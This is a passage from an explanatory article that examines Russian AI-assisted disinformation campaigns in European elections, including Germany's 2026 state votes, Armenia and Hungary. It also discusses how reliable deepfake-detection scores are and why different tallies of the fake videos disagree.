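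Some of the weeping men had the faces of real people. Alexei Gubanov, a Russian YouTuber in exile, recognised his own face on a man in Ukrainian uniform and had to tell people that it wasn't him. A video can therefore be a deepfake even when AI generated the whole scene.

Other videos are German-language TikTok sketches that don't pose as news. In them, a schoolchild given a bad mark gets the top mark after saying "I am from Ukraine", a passenger without a ticket ends up driving the train, and a policeman frees a robber who says he is Ukrainian. UNN's *A network of AI fakes discrediting Ukrainians was discovered on German TikTok* reports that all of the sketches are AI-made, citing Ukraine's Centre for Countering Disinformation. The centre, which is a Ukrainian state body, said that they fit Russia's strategy of turning Europeans against refugees. They do fit it, but a German who resents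 refugees or an account owner who wants clicks might also make them.

The same doubt applies to much of the fully AI-generated video. Maldita.es' *TikTok is financing polarization in Europe and elsewhere* (2026) tracked 550 TikTok accounts that posted more than 5,800 AI videos of supposed political protests, connected to 18 countries, with over 89 million views. Some of the people running the accounts used emotional political falsehoods to build a following and make money, either by selling the account or by collecting payments from TikTok's programme for creators. NewsGuard's Alice Lee found the clips of weeping soldiers remarkably similar across platforms and languages, but told AFP that there was no clear evidence of coordination. Pro-Ukrainian accounts also post apparently AI-generated videos of Russian soldiers complaining about their equipment.

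Poland's government was more certain about a burst of clips in late December 2025, in which AI-generated young women called for Poland to leave the EU. Its spokesman said there was "no doubt" of Russian disinformation and that the videos contained Russian syntax, according to Mosolova. The European Commission began examining TikTok's handling of the clips, according to heise online's *AI disinformation on TikTok*. Such syntax is a reasonable clue to who wrote a script, but scripts can also be machine-translated.

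### What a score of 97 per cent means

NewsGuard ran the Marsters clip through Hive, a commercial detection tool, which rated the latter part of the audio 97 per cent certain to be AI-generated. Developers train classifiers like Hive on many genuine and synthetic samples, and the software learns statistical differences between them, such as unnatural regularities in the sound. It then scores, as a percentage, how closely a new clip resembles the synthetic samples.

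The chance that the clip is fake depends partly on how often the tool is wrong and how common AI voices are among the clips being tested (the base rate), so it is not necessarily 97 per cent.

Suppose a newsroom tests 1,000 clips, of which 100 have an AI voice and 900 have a human one. If the tool gives a score of 97 or more to 90 per cent of the AI voices and 5 per cent of the human ones, 90 AI clips and 45 human clips will score that high. A third of the 135 clips scoring at least 97 would therefore have a human voice.

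In general, if *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of AI clips that the tool flags and *f* the share of human clips that it flags by mistake, the probability that a flagged clip has an AI voice is

*s* × *b* / (*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)).

With the same error rates, if 1 per cent of clips are made with AI, the chance that a flagged clip is AI-made falls to about 15 per cent. It rises to about 95 per cent if half of all clips are made with AI. These error rates are invented, and Hive's may be much lower. Still, a clip with a given score is more likely to be AI-made if it comes from a source that often uses AI than if it comes from a stranger's phone.

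The Marsters clip came from such a source. Researchers who studied Matryoshka's output over eight months found that most of it involved AI tools, according to RSN. NewsGuard's analysts had also heard the flat delivery themselves. NewsGuard's conclusion is probably right, but this context supports it at least as much as the 97 per cent does.

Detection tools can also disagree about the same recording. In March 2025 Weber's newsroom, DW, tested an audio clip in which the American vice-president, JD Vance, seemed to criticize Elon Musk. A University at Buffalo platform that combines several detectors rated it 90 to 100 per cent likely to be fake, while a tool called Hiya put the chance that AI had made it at 47 per cent. DW Innovation's *Synthetic audio detectors tested*, which tried three free tools, concluded that journalists still lack a dependable detector for synthetic voices.

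Detection software also sometimes misses alterations that a trained observer can plainly see, so a low score does not prove that a video is authentic. Of the 35 or more flag videos that ISW suspected were fake, software identified at least 10 with high confidence. It did not necessarily miss the rest, since ISW's suspicions may be wrong in some cases.

Even a perfect detector could show only whether a video was made with AI, while most viewers also want to know who made it, why, and whether its story is true. Hive's detector rated a Trump-like voice in a TikTok video with 578,000 views as 99 per cent likely to be AI-generated. DW discussed that video alongside content farms, businesses that produce cheap videos in bulk, but the score doesn't identify the maker or the motive. It doesn't settle whether the story is true either, since an honest broadcaster can use a synthetic narrator and an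 actor can read out a lie. AFP found a video of a supposed "personal shopper" for Ukraine's first lady, whose face came from a database of advertising photographs. Other false witnesses wear a mask or have their faces blurred. In the cases of Hutton and Read, the original recording and the man's own denial are better evidence than any detector score.

### How many incidents involve AI

The broadest official count comes from the EU's diplomatic service, the European External Action Service (EEAS). In its annual report on foreign information manipulation, the EEAS (2026) recorded 540 incidents worldwide in 2025. It defines an incident as an action by one or more actors who pursue specific objectives and intend to deceive, so a single incident can include many posts. Of the 540 incidents, 147 (27 per cent) involved AI, compared with 41 incidents the year before.

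The increase of more than three and a half times in a year fits what other researchers have seen, but it covers AI-written text, pictures, translation and automated distribution as well as video, and Chinese operations as well as Russian ones. The service attributed 29 per cent of all incidents to Russia and 6 per cent to China. It left the other 65 per cent unattributed, though it saw signs of coordination with known Russian or Chinese networks. It also warned that its sample is selective and does not represent all such activity. Analysts will find more AI content if they look harder for it, and they will miss some of the most convincing examples.

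The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *russia and China Stepping up Hybrid Pressure on the EU's Information Space* (2026) misreported the EU report as having found 540 incidents that involved AI, up from 180. The 540 is the total for all incidents, nearly four times the number that involved AI. The mistake may be innocent, but it is a good reason to check the EU's own text.

The share is lower in fact-checkers' records. In December 2025, 252 of the 1,605 articles by members of the European Digital Media Observatory's network dealt with falsehoods that used AI, according to the AFP investigation. That was a record 16 per cent, up from 14 per cent in November. These articles cover falsehoods of every origin and subject, so their share isn't directly comparable with the earlier one. In both collections, though, most cases had no identified AI component.

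By these measures, the directorate's phrase "one of the key tools" is defensible if it means that Russian operations now use AI routinely. The figures do not support it if it means that the operations could not do without AI. The EU's diplomats similarly described synthetic audio as standard in video production and noted that Matryoshka and Storm-1516 had gone from generic AI narrators to cloned voices.

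### Decisive or merely convenient?

Chris Kremidas-Courtney, an analyst at the European Policy Centre in Brussels, told Mosolova that AI systems can generate "persuasion at scale, for pennies" and called this a revolution in political influence. An article on TechCentral.ie about Matryoshka's fake celebrity endorsements instead describes "a boring supply chain" of a scraped clip, a cheap voice model, a hashtag and an algorithm that rewards outrage. They disagree more about whether making the clips was ever the hard part than about the technology.

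The growth in output supports Kremidas-Courtney. The EEAS estimated that there were more than 700 Matryoshka videos in 2025, with up to 20 on a single day. Atanasova and colleagues had earlier collected about 150 over roughly ten months. The two teams collected their material differently, and a larger staff or budget could also have raised production. But the researchers cited by RSN attribute the increase to free consumer AI tools, which let the operators produce several versions of the same story at once.

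AI also makes it cheaper to work in many languages, because operators can translate a script and have it read aloud without hiring native speakers. *Beyond the Battlefield* (2026), a joint study by the EU's EEAS and Ukraine's Centre for Countering Disinformation (CCD), concluded that AI-enabled mass production, amplification across platforms and the laundering of information through other sites together significantly lower the cost of manipulation and extend its reach. It is less clear whether AI also makes operators faster. Matryoshka's fake New York Times report about Hamas was just as prompt in 2024, before the network's videos had narrators.

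In a few cases, AI does more than save time or money, because it lets small teams do things that were previously out of their reach. An editor with ordinary software could not have made Alan Read deliver a new speech in his own voice. Impersonators could imitate a famous politician, but few could have imitated an obscure theatre professor. Film studios have long been able to show soldiers in a town they never entered, but a military blogger could not have done so in an afternoon.

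AI may be merely a convenience, because someone still has to run accounts and find viewers once a clip is finished. Euronews (2026) reviewed a set of Matryoshka videos about Zelensky and found at least ten accounts posting them within two hours with near-identical captions. Several of the accounts were new and had no history. The EEAS judged that much of the AI material in 2025 was poor, that its makers preferred quantity to quality, and that few real users engaged with it. Storm-1516 was the only operation in its survey to enter genuine public debate, and it did so with the help of paid influencers and, in Moldova, footage of polling stations as well as AI.

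Some Russian practitioners share these doubts. *Russia, AI and the Future of Disinformation Warfare*, a paper from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, examined what Russian state-affiliated and pro-Russian groups write about AI on their own channels. Many boasted of it, but channels linked to the mercenary group Wagner complained that crude AI pictures and videos damaged the credibility of better work. One Telegram channel was recruiting artists who could "control generation rather than rely on luck", so its operators evidently didn't think the software could do the job alone. Public boasts and recruitment notices are partly advertising, however, and the study did not look inside the intelligence services.

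This evidence suggests that AI has made videos much cheaper to produce and has let small operations imitate other people's voices convincingly. It has done much less to help them attract viewers.

### American and Chinese models

Little of this depends on Russian technology. Users quoted in RUSI's study were frustrated with the Russian chatbots GigaChat and YandexGPT, which sometimes dodged questions about Crimea or failed to describe it as Russian, and many preferred Western tools. *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation* (Hanhijärvi, 2026), a paper for the European Centre of Excellence for Countering Hybrid Threats, also found that actors linked to Russia rely on tools available on the open market and cannot devote significant resources to building their own. Its data end in September 2025, just before Sora 2 spread.

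OpenAI's Sora is the best-documented video tool because its logo is still visible in some of the clips. AFP also mentions Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro. The Russian AI expert Arman Tuganbaev told the BBC that "second-tier apps" from smaller companies let users make videos of specific people, which OpenAI tries to prevent.

Evidence that Chinese models were used comes from ISW's study of the flag videos. Detection software indicated that the clips it had identified as AI-altered came from Sora and from Seedance, a video model made by ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. The software infers both the use of AI and the model from traces in the picture, so its identification of the model is less reliable than a visible logo. OpenAI closed Sora's website and app in April 2026 and reportedly planned to end access for outside developers on 24 September. ISW expected Russian users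 to switch to Seedance or other models, possibly including ones the Russian government might develop.

Seedance is publicly available, so a Russian blogger can use it without help from Beijing. Hanhijärvi thought cooperation with China could become important to Russia's future AI capabilities, but found that the two countries' information operations echo each other only when their separate interests coincide.

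## The 2026 campaign to divide Germany and smear its candidates

Germany is the only EU country that the Ukrainian directorate described in recognizable detail, so the German case is the best test of its statement. In September 2026 Germans elected state parliaments in Berlin and in two eastern states, Saxony-Anhalt and Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania, while Lower Saxony in the west held local elections. That summer the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) led the polls in both eastern states. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien wrote in the Euronews article *Fake videos exploit Germany's East-West divide before key elections* that the party hoped for more than 40 per cent of the vote, which would bring its first state government within reach.

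Earlier that year, before elections in Bavaria and Baden-Württemberg, Matryoshka had circulated a fake Spiegel report that Mossad and the UN had warned of terrorist attacks in Germany, according to The Insider's *Pro-Kremlin Matryoshka bot network spreading terrorist attack scares*. The summer campaign was more local and much more personal than that story, which could have frightened voters anywhere in the country.

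### Calls to bring back the border

The first known posts date from 24 June. By 26 June, the news agency dpa-AFX was reporting on forged content with German media logos, under a headline suggesting that the aim might be division (dpa-AFX's *Gefälschte Posts vor Landtagswahlen* (2026)). In the first week, Antibot4Navalny found at least 49 videos, 12 newspaper covers and a picture of supposed graffiti, on X, Bluesky and TikTok.

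Several fakes portrayed eastern Germans as victims of westerners. One false cover claimed that the West hates the East. A clip with the logo of the public broadcaster ZDF claimed that western landlords would rather rent to foreigners than to eastern Germans. Another, under the name of the tabloid Bild, claimed that eastern children were more likely to fall victim to paedophiles, most of them from the West. The makers also invented a quote in which Julia Klöckner, the president of the federal parliament, called eastern Germans "mentally deficient".

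Other fakes presented a return to a divided Germany as the remedy. NewsGuard found forged covers of the dailies Tagesspiegel and Handelsblatt that showed the film director Christopher Nolan and several of his actors calling for it. The campaign used the hashtag #TimeToDivideGermany, and some posts called a new division a "historical necessity". NewsGuard's analysts thought this was the first Russian campaign to call for undoing reunification. Vladimir Putin and his predecessors had previously taken credit for reunification as a peaceful end to the Cold War.

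Several of the fakes cite surveys that nobody carried out. According to one, in the style of Der Spiegel, more than 82 per cent of Germans under 30 support redivision. Weber compared the fake Eurostat survey, in which most western Germans called reunification a mistake, with a real poll, the ARD DeutschlandTrend of October 2025, in which 64 per cent of western respondents were satisfied with the state of reunification. The questions differ, but hardly anyone who is satisfied with reunification would call it a historic mistake. Those who do should come almost entirely from the remaining 36 per cent, and even people in that group can be unhappy with how reunification turned out without regretting it.

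### Murder, sex and a tennis player

Eric Stehr, a student, was second on the Left party's list in Saxony-Anhalt. According to fakes about him, he had killed his grandmother to inherit her flat, killed a webcam model out of jealousy and organised secret LGBTQ sex parties at a university. He had also supposedly helped the Bauhaus University in Weimar give western students better marks, an accusation that fit the East-West theme. InternetUA listed these accusations in a summary of the German version of Weber's article. The police told Weber that they did not suspect Stehr of murder, and a university spokesperson knew of no sex parties or marking scandal. Stehr wavered between amusement and concern.

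One story claimed that Berlin's mayor, Kai Wegner of the conservative Christian Democratic Union (CDU), had murdered a tennis player, but the city's police knew of no recent killing that matched it. *Russian disinformation targets voting system and candidates in German elections* (Flannery, 2026) reports that Olaf Lies, the Social Democrat who heads Lower Saxony's government, appeared in a false story about sexual abuse.

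The campaign also targeted less well-known politicians. The Center for Monitoring, Analysis and Strategy (CeMAS), a Berlin non-profit that studies extremism and disinformation, found false claims about 53 politicians in videos from July and August. The accusations included murder, corruption, fraud and addiction (Smirnova and Meyer, 2026, in *Desinformation vor Landtagswahlen*).

Julia Smirnova, one of the two CeMAS researchers, told Weber that Russian influence campaigns do not usually single out candidates in regional elections. Germany's domestic intelligence agency, the Federal Office for the Protection of the Constitution (BfV), also said in August that state and local politicians had become targets for the first time. They are in some ways easier to smear than ministers, because most voters know too little about a student running for a state parliament to judge whether an accusation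 is out of character, and the student has no press office to answer it.

The operators don't seem to have cared much which accusation people believed. Within three weeks, one account accused the same Left candidate of antisemitism, sharing content that demeaned disabled people, organising political violence and sexually abusing animals. Maristany de las Casas (2026), in *An old dog with no new tricks*, an investigation for ISD, saw this as a test of which claims would catch on. He also found that the great majority of the stories had already been used against politicians in Hungary and Armenia. The clip in which the actor James Marsters seems to back the division of Germany was adapted from one in which he seemed to oppose weapons for Ukraine.

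In the week before Saxony-Anhalt voted, the material became more violent. On 31 August the network published two fake quotations, one in which the actor Daniel Brühl threatened to shoot the chancellor, Friedrich Merz, and one in which the model Heidi Klum wished that the leaders of four parties would die in a plane crash. The next day it began a second hashtag, #StopMerzToday, for which it took real clips of Sarah Jessica Parker and Mike Tyson from Cameo, where celebrities sell short personal messages, and extended them with imitated voices attacking Merz.

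### Why the counts differ

The published totals range from 20 to 269, and all of them can be right.

| Who counted | Period in 2026 | What they counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibot4Navalny | First week | Separate fakes on X, Bluesky and TikTok | 62 (49 videos, 12 covers, 1 graffiti image) |
| Weber | 24 June to early August | Posts on X, Bluesky and TikTok | More than 180 |
| NewsGuard | Two months to 11 August | Videos and reports in favour of redivision | 20 |
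| Smirnova and Meyer | 30 June to 28 August | Different videos about the elections | 141 |
| Maristany de las Casas | 24 June to 1 September | Posts on X | 269 |

NewsGuard's figure is so low because it counts only items in which somebody argues for redividing Germany. It excludes a clip about unfair landlords, which feeds the same resentment without anyone proposing a border, and a false murder story, which is unrelated to division. Weber's total counts posts rather than separate clips, and it overlaps with the first-week figure because both come from Antibot4Navalny's archive.

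The ISD and CeMAS totals are the most useful to compare because both organisations monitored the campaign themselves over nearly the same period. Dividing ISD's 269 posts by CeMAS's 141 videos gives just under two posts per video, close to the pattern VIGINUM saw in 2024, when two or three accounts usually posted each new clip. The comparison is rough because ISD's posts also include pictures, but it suggests that both teams tracked the same operation and that neither missed most of it.

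The number of posts shows how hard the operators worked, but not how many people they reached. In *Einflussnahme auf Landtagswahlen*, an investigation for CORRECTIV, Bernhard (2026) concluded that hardly any Germans saw the posts.

### The parties that the network spared

In early August Smirnova said the campaign had targeted candidates of every party except the AfD and the Sahra Wagenknecht Alliance (BSW), a newer party that is left-wing on economics and conservative on culture. Both parties want to end EU sanctions against Russia. ISD's larger collection, which runs to 1 September, includes posts attacking the CDU, the Social Democrats (SPD), the Greens, the Left and the liberal Free Democrats (FDP), but none attacking the AfD or the BSW.

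The network chose its targets partly according to local politics. About 38 per cent of the posts referred to the September elections in general and mostly attacked the federal government, a coalition of Merz's conservatives and the SPD. Posts about a particular election usually named candidates. The network attacked FDP candidates only in Saxony-Anhalt, where the party was in government, and not in Berlin, where it had no seats.

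The operators smeared no AfD politicians for more than two months, although doing so would have infuriated the party's supporters. This suggests that they wanted more than to set Germans against each other. The BfV described the victims as politicians whose parties hold positions "not in line with the strategic interests of the Russian Federation", in a warning quoted by The Insider (2026). Support for Ukraine explains most of the targets but not the Left, which has opposed sending German weapons there. Maristany de las Casas suggested that the network was attacking established parties with experience of government, perhaps to strengthen their populist rivals. That would include the Left, which has governed in several states.

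### Weekdays, English and a Russian abbreviation

ISD found posts on 21 separate days between 24 June and 1 September, all of them from Monday to Friday. That period has 70 days, of which 20 fall on a weekend. If the 21 active days had been spread at random, the chance of missing every weekend day would have been

C(50, 21) / C(70, 21) ≈ 0.00018,

or about 1 in 5,700. Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* days out of *n*. The calculation assumes that ISD looked as carefully at weekends as on other days. Weber noticed the same pattern in a different set of posts, so the weekday rhythm is almost certainly real.

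The posting times are less informative. The posts appeared between 9 in the morning and 9 in the evening, German time, with 61 per cent between 3 and 7 in the afternoon. Moscow is an hour ahead in summer, so this would fit an office there with a late shift, but also an office in Warsaw or Istanbul, or operators anywhere who timed their posts for when Americans are awake.

A better clue is the wording of a Spanish-language post about two FDP politicians in Saxony-Anhalt, Lydia Hüskens and Andreas Silbersack, which gave their party as the "SvDP". No such abbreviation exists in German or Spanish, but in Russian "Free Democratic Party" is *Svobodnaya demokraticheskaya partiya*, which shortens to SvDP. The most likely explanation is that somebody drafted the text in Russian and used software that translated the sentence into Spanish but only transliterated the abbreviation. This is a single error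 in one post, and even if the text was written in Russian, that doesn't show who the writer worked for.

Other mistakes suggest haste. One post misspelled Stehr's name and carried a video about a Green candidate. Another wrongly described Hendrik Lange, of the Left party, as a Green.

Oddly, little of the campaign was in German. About 90 per cent of ISD's 269 posts were in English and only seven were in German, the same number as in Spanish, although 20 of the 31 outlets that the makers imitated are German. A pensioner in rural Saxony-Anhalt is unlikely to read an English post attributed to a German broadcaster. Bernhard, who also saw posts in Japanese, took the languages as a sign that the operators wanted press coverage more than direct contact with voters, but automatic translation and indifference could produce the same result. Although the languages did not follow particular votes, the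 timing and the choice of victims did, as one would expect of a campaign aimed at elections.

### The grievances behind the theme

Dividing Germany again has no serious support in German politics, but many of the resentments the fakes exploit are real. Lea Frühwirth, another CeMAS researcher, told Euronews that reunification "did not take place at eye level". She said many people in the East report that western Germans treated them badly, and that structural differences persist. Someone who has felt looked down on may find it easy to believe a false story about a western landlord who turns away easterners.

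People in Saxony-Anhalt also have material worries. In a survey by the polling institute Infratest dimap before the election, 70 per cent of people there felt overwhelmed by rising prices and 58 per cent saw their standard of living under threat. Among AfD supporters the figures were 89 and 80 per cent. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *2026 Saxony-Anhalt state election* (2026), an analysis by a think tank close to the Greens, considers these fears partly justified. The state has ageing rural districts and a chemical industry in deep crisis, and the chipmaker Intel did not go ahead with its plans to build there. Households also own less than elsewhere, so they have less to fall back on if someone loses a job.

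This makes it difficult to separate the campaign's influence from the grievances it exploits. An eastern German who says in October that the West despises the East may have got that view from a fake video, but is far more likely to have held it for years.

### Fraud stories and the vote

Election fraud became a prominent theme as the 6 September vote in Saxony-Anhalt approached. DW examined five Matryoshka videos, each about a minute long, posted by accounts with no followers. The videos accused the CDU of registering ballots in the names of Nazi soldiers and campaigning through dead residents' social media pages. One credited the discovery to Lars Wienand, a reporter at the news site T-Online, who told DW he had reported nothing of the kind.

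A more elaborate video showed a man in white gloves crossing out votes for the AfD. All three spoiled ballots bore the same name, and none had the punched hole that lets blind voters position a template. The Gnida Project, a group that tracks Russian disinformation, attributed the video to Storm-1516. Flannery's round-up wrongly treats Matryoshka and Storm-1516 as two names for one operation. Western authorities have tied Storm-1516 to the GRU, so merging the two would extend that finding to Matryoshka without new evidence.

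Not all of the fraud claims were Russian. The newspaper Die Zeit mistakenly reported that officials in the city of Halle had begun counting postal votes in the afternoon, when they were only preparing the ballots. A right-wing German journalist posted a screenshot as proof of a scandal. That post had over 160,000 views, compared with 10,000 for a post with the staged ballot film that DW examined.

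The AfD won clearly but fell three seats short of a majority. The table's vote shares come from the Heinrich Böll Foundation, and its seat numbers come from the state's official provisional list of elected members, Sachsen-Anhalt's *Landtagswahl 2026* (2026). The second column shows how many times ISD's posts about this election mentioned each party.

| Party | Mentions in the fakes | Vote (%) | Change (points) | Seats |
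|---|---|---|---|---|
| AfD | 0 | 43.8 | +23.0 | 39 |
| CDU | 30 | 17.2 | −19.9 | 15 |
| SPD | 22 | 9.3 | +0.9 | 8 |
| Greens | 27 | 8.9 | +3.0 | 8 |
| Left | 18 | 8.6 | −2.4 | 8 |
| BSW | 0 | Over 5 | New party | 5 |
| FDP | 13 | Under 5 | Lost all its seats | 0 |

The results in the top two rows do not by themselves show that the videos swayed voters. The Greens, whom the network attacked almost as often as the CDU, had their best result ever in the state, and Stehr and Lange both won seats. The AfD had been far ahead in early polls and had already come first in the state's local elections in 2024. Its voters named anger at the federal government and agreement with the party among their reasons, and four in ten said they had chosen it because of its leading candidate, Ulrich Siegmund. Turnout rose by 17.5 points to a record 77.8 per cent.

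Lower Saxony's local elections were due on 13 September, and those in Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania and Berlin on 20 September. The campaign was still using the redivision theme at the start of the month, when ISD recorded new images of supposed graffiti. The fraud stories continued after the first vote. On 24 September, Euronews' *Wahlen in Deutschland* (2026) described videos claiming that the AfD was missing from postal ballots or that somebody was destroying its votes, and compared the methods to those of Storm-1516. By late November, Matryoshka was targeting Spain's election, Euronews reported.

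### How much of the statement the German case confirms

The directorate described the videos' appearance and content accurately. The stolen logos, the false accusations of crime and indecency, the invented quotations and the calls to restore two German states are all documented, often in several independent collections. The videos were also meant to create an impression of high tension, as the directorate said.

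The directorate's emphasis on AI needs qualifying. ISD thought about 40 per cent of the campaign's videos used AI-generated voices. The makers may have needed only ordinary editing software for the other videos and the forged covers.

German officials also blamed Russia, but they described the organisers differently. Reuters' *Russia steps up disinformation before German elections, security sources say* (2026) reported in early August that the campaigns often targeted the AfD's local rivals. According to European Pravda's *Media* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the same report, four security sources said the authorities were confident that the campaigns were coordinated centrally from Russia through a network of companies. That leaves open who hired the companies, so it does not confirm the directorate's claim about Russia's special services.

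Almost everything in the German part of the directorate's statement was public three months before 19 November. DW described the campaign on 3 August and NewsGuard on 11 August, and the BfV's warning followed in mid-August. InternetUA, which later carried the directorate's accusation, gave Ukrainian readers the main facts on 5 August.

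## False videos in other European elections

The Ukrainian directorate said that manipulation and false videos about elections were increasing in Central Europe, and that Russian services had already used similar methods in Eastern Europe and the South Caucasus. The claim about earlier elections is easier to check because those campaigns are over and several teams have studied them.

### Moldova and Armenia

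Moldova elected a parliament in September 2025. The pro-EU president, Maia Sandu, was not a candidate herself, but her party was running. Matryoshka spread false claims about her and fake images of her execution, according to Kyiv Post's *‘Kill Orbán’*. Storm-1516 was also active in Moldova and used AI to some extent. Sandu's Party of Action and Solidarity won about half the vote and kept its majority.

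The campaign against Armenia lasted longer and is better documented. Its prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, wants closer ties with the EU and faced pro-Russian rivals in the election of 7 June 2026. *All operations on Armenia* (Bodnar and N., 2026), an ISD investigation, counted more than 30 Storm-1516 campaigns against the country between April 2025 and April 2026, more than against any other country. The first used a video in which an allegedly underage girl accused Pashinyan of rape. Later stories accused him of running brothels, burning crosses and refusing to allow a statue of Jesus.

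Matryoshka also took part, using its usual forged logos, most often Politico's. About two dozen clips combined real footage of celebrities with apparently AI-generated speech attacking Pashinyan. Nine of them, each with a different celebrity, appeared within two days in April.

Forged logos, smears and AI all appeared in Armenia, and smears and AI are documented in Moldova. The directorate was right about at least one country in each region, but Russia was not the only source of falsehoods there. *Foreign and domestic*, a DFRLab research brief (Buziashvili, 2026), covers both foreign and domestic manipulation in elections in Moldova, Armenia, Georgia and Azerbaijan.

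DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) examined 45 Storm-1516 campaigns on X. In a sample of 15 campaigns, 475 posts had 149.5 million views but only 175,781 interactions, about one for every 850 views. About 91 per cent of the posts were in English, and Armenian appeared in only two of the 15 campaigns. DFRLab concluded that the operation aimed to shape foreigners' opinion of Armenia rather than Armenians' own.

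That conclusion applies better to X than to the whole operation, because Storm-1516 also used Armenian-language websites. DFRLab found stray Russian words in otherwise fluent articles on three sites, including a Russian stem for "headquarters" with a correct Armenian ending. It suspected that an automated system had translated the articles from Russian but could not confirm this. The later German campaign contained a similar clue, the Russian party abbreviation.

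To find accounts that worked together, DFRLab compared the wording of posts within each campaign. Its script gave every word and pair of words in a post the weight

*f* × log(*N* / *n*),

where *f* is how often the term occurs in the post, *N* is the number of posts and *n* is the number that contain the term. Rare wording therefore counts for more than common wording. The script then calculated the cosine similarity of each pair of posts, which is 1 if their wording is identical and 0 if they share no terms. DFRLab treated anything above 0.75 as high. Six accounts posted near-identical messages in between eight and twelve campaigns each.

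People who write about the same event use the same names and places, so a high score does not prove coordination. DFRLab also machine-translated 56 of the 529 messages, which tends to make different phrasings more alike. The repetition across so many campaigns is more persuasive than any single score. DFRLab had moderate confidence that some of the accounts were posting for money.

The operations also used methods other than video. DFRLab's *From Chisinau to Yerevan* (2026), a joint investigation with the Armenian outlet CivilNet, found that the Russian organisation Evrazia was copying its Moldovan methods in Armenia. Evrazia offered media schools, camps and aid to poor communities, and worked with a representative of a pro-Russian party to set up an online petition about a religious cause.

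Pashinyan's Civil Contract party won 49.7 per cent of the vote and 64 seats, against 29 for the pro-Russian Strong Armenia, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). Within hours of the preliminary result, Russian officials and commentators said that Pashinyan had really lost because his party had less than half the vote, and that there had been massive fraud. Euromaidan Press' *Russia recycles its Moldova script to brand Armenia’s election illegitimate, ISW says* (2026) describes this as a story Moscow had used before. Claims of a rigged vote can therefore still be useful to Russia after the side it opposes has won.

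### Germany in February 2025

A few days before Germany's federal election of 23 February 2025, a two-minute video on X seemed to show somebody destroying ballots cast for the AfD. Šlerka (2025) reports in *Hacking Democracy* that German security services attributed it to Storm-1516. The staged film from Saxony-Anhalt a year and a half later told much the same story.

Storm-1516 had prepared for the election by creating more than 100 websites that posed as news outlets, with names such as Hamburger Post. CORRECTIV, NewsGuard and the Gnida Project documented them. Most of the sites' content was AI-written text that paraphrased right-wing and pro-Russian media, and the operators mixed the false stories into it. One claimed that Robert Habeck, a leading Green, had abused a young woman. Another claimed that Germany had agreed to accept 1.9 million Kenyan workers, when the real agreement was for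 several thousand. A post about this story on a pro-Russian Telegram channel had over 50,000 views.

AI supplied the articles surrounding the false stories. Šlerka does not mention any use of AI in the ballot video, which the makers could have shot with paper and a camera. Matryoshka contributed 15 fake videos in three days at the end of January.

The conservative CDU/CSU, whose candidate Friedrich Merz was the subject of a false child-abuse story, came first with 28.5 per cent. The AfD doubled its share to 20.8 per cent and came second.

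### Hungary's home-made AI campaign

In Hungary's election of 12 April 2026, Péter Magyar's Tisza party challenged Viktor Orbán, who had been prime minister since 2010 and was one of the few EU leaders on good terms with Moscow. Matryoshka and Storm-1516 were both active during the campaign, mostly to Orbán's advantage.

Matryoshka exploited a real quarrel between Budapest and Kyiv. Russian oil had stopped flowing to Hungary through Ukraine in January, and Hungary was blocking a €90 billion EU loan to Kyiv. In March, The Insider described five of the network's fakes. One carried the Reuters logo and falsely claimed that Zelensky had told Politico that only "retards" could support Orbán, and that the editors had cut the answer. The supposed cut explained in advance why nobody could find the remark in the published interview.

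Other clips invented an assassination attempt and a coup against Orbán, according to Telex's *Russian bot network spreads fake news about assassination attempt against Orbán* (2026). Radio Moldova's *From Chisinau to Budapest* called these clips "sophisticated deepfakes", though journalists sometimes use "deepfake" for any false video. The description may fit some of them, but The Insider's descriptions of the first five mention only stolen logos and invented quotations.

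Storm-1516 made more effort to reach Hungarian voters. It spread a false claim that Magyar would bring back conscription, which his party's manifesto ruled out. Two Facebook advertisements from a page posing as a beauty salon carried the claim to more than 20,000 people in Hungary, most of them over 50. *How a Russian propaganda unit is targeting Hungary's elections* (Paternoster, 2026) also describes a fake Euronews website that attributed insults about Donald Trump to Magyar. ISD found that the site was one of six that the operation had registered within two weeks, with articles in English and Hungarian.

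*Hungary for more* (Murray, Linvill and Warren, 2026), a Clemson University report, found that the operation also used influencers, who were probably paid, and a network of commercial marketing accounts with links to Africa. At least seven accounts from that network also appeared in DFRLab's Armenian data. The same hired accounts may therefore have promoted false stories about two countries whose politics they had no obvious reason to follow.

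Hungarians saw far more disinformation from their own politicians than from abroad. Desmarais (2026) reports in *‘Fabricating proof’*, a Euronews article, that Szilárd Teczár of the Hungarian fact-checking site Lakmusz estimated that at least 90 per cent was domestic, and possibly more when accounting for how many people it reached. The figure is a guess, but his team had followed the campaign closely for months.

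EDMO's *The Endgame for Hungary* (2026), a brief based on Lakmusz's work, found AI-generated material throughout the campaign run by Orbán's party, Fidesz, and its allies. The party's Budapest branch posted a video in which a Hungarian soldier is executed at the front while his daughter waits for him at home. In another, from a pro-government group, the president of the European Commission telephones Magyar and orders him, in Hungarian, to send money to Ukraine. Lakmusz did not fact-check these videos because viewers could easily recognise them as artificial. Fidesz's campaign director posted a more deceptive clip, a realistic video in which Magyar seemed to discuss his party's pension policy in words he had never said.

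The Russian stories had a much smaller audience. Many were in English and appeared on X, which matters less in Hungarian politics than Facebook. Storm-1516's stories about a priest critical of Orbán and a Tisza politician reached around 100,000 Facebook users through advertisements but did not get into the mainstream media. Lakmusz's *The Matryoshka’s operation has been activated, Péter Magyar got the “truth serum”* reported that Matryoshka's first five videos had not gone viral in Hungary either. Most of the network's posts on X showed around 100,000 views, but Antibot4Navalny thought the operators had probably inflated the counts.

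It is therefore risky to assume that an AI video that helped Orbán came from Russia. The day before the vote, The Insider published an investigation into Russian efforts to help him. RBC-Ukraine's summary, *Kremlin launches covert operation to help Orbán win election* (2026), lists Matryoshka's fakes as well as numerous AI-generated videos on TikTok and Facebook warning that Hungarians would have to fight for Ukraine if Tisza won. Fidesz was openly campaigning on the same fear. Lakmusz found similar videos on the accounts of Fidesz politicians and their allies, and on anonymous Facebook pages. Russians may have run some of the anonymous pages, but one cannot tell from the message alone.

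Tisza won 138 of the 199 seats, a two-thirds majority, and Orbán lost power after 16 years.

### Poland and the claimed increase in Central Europe

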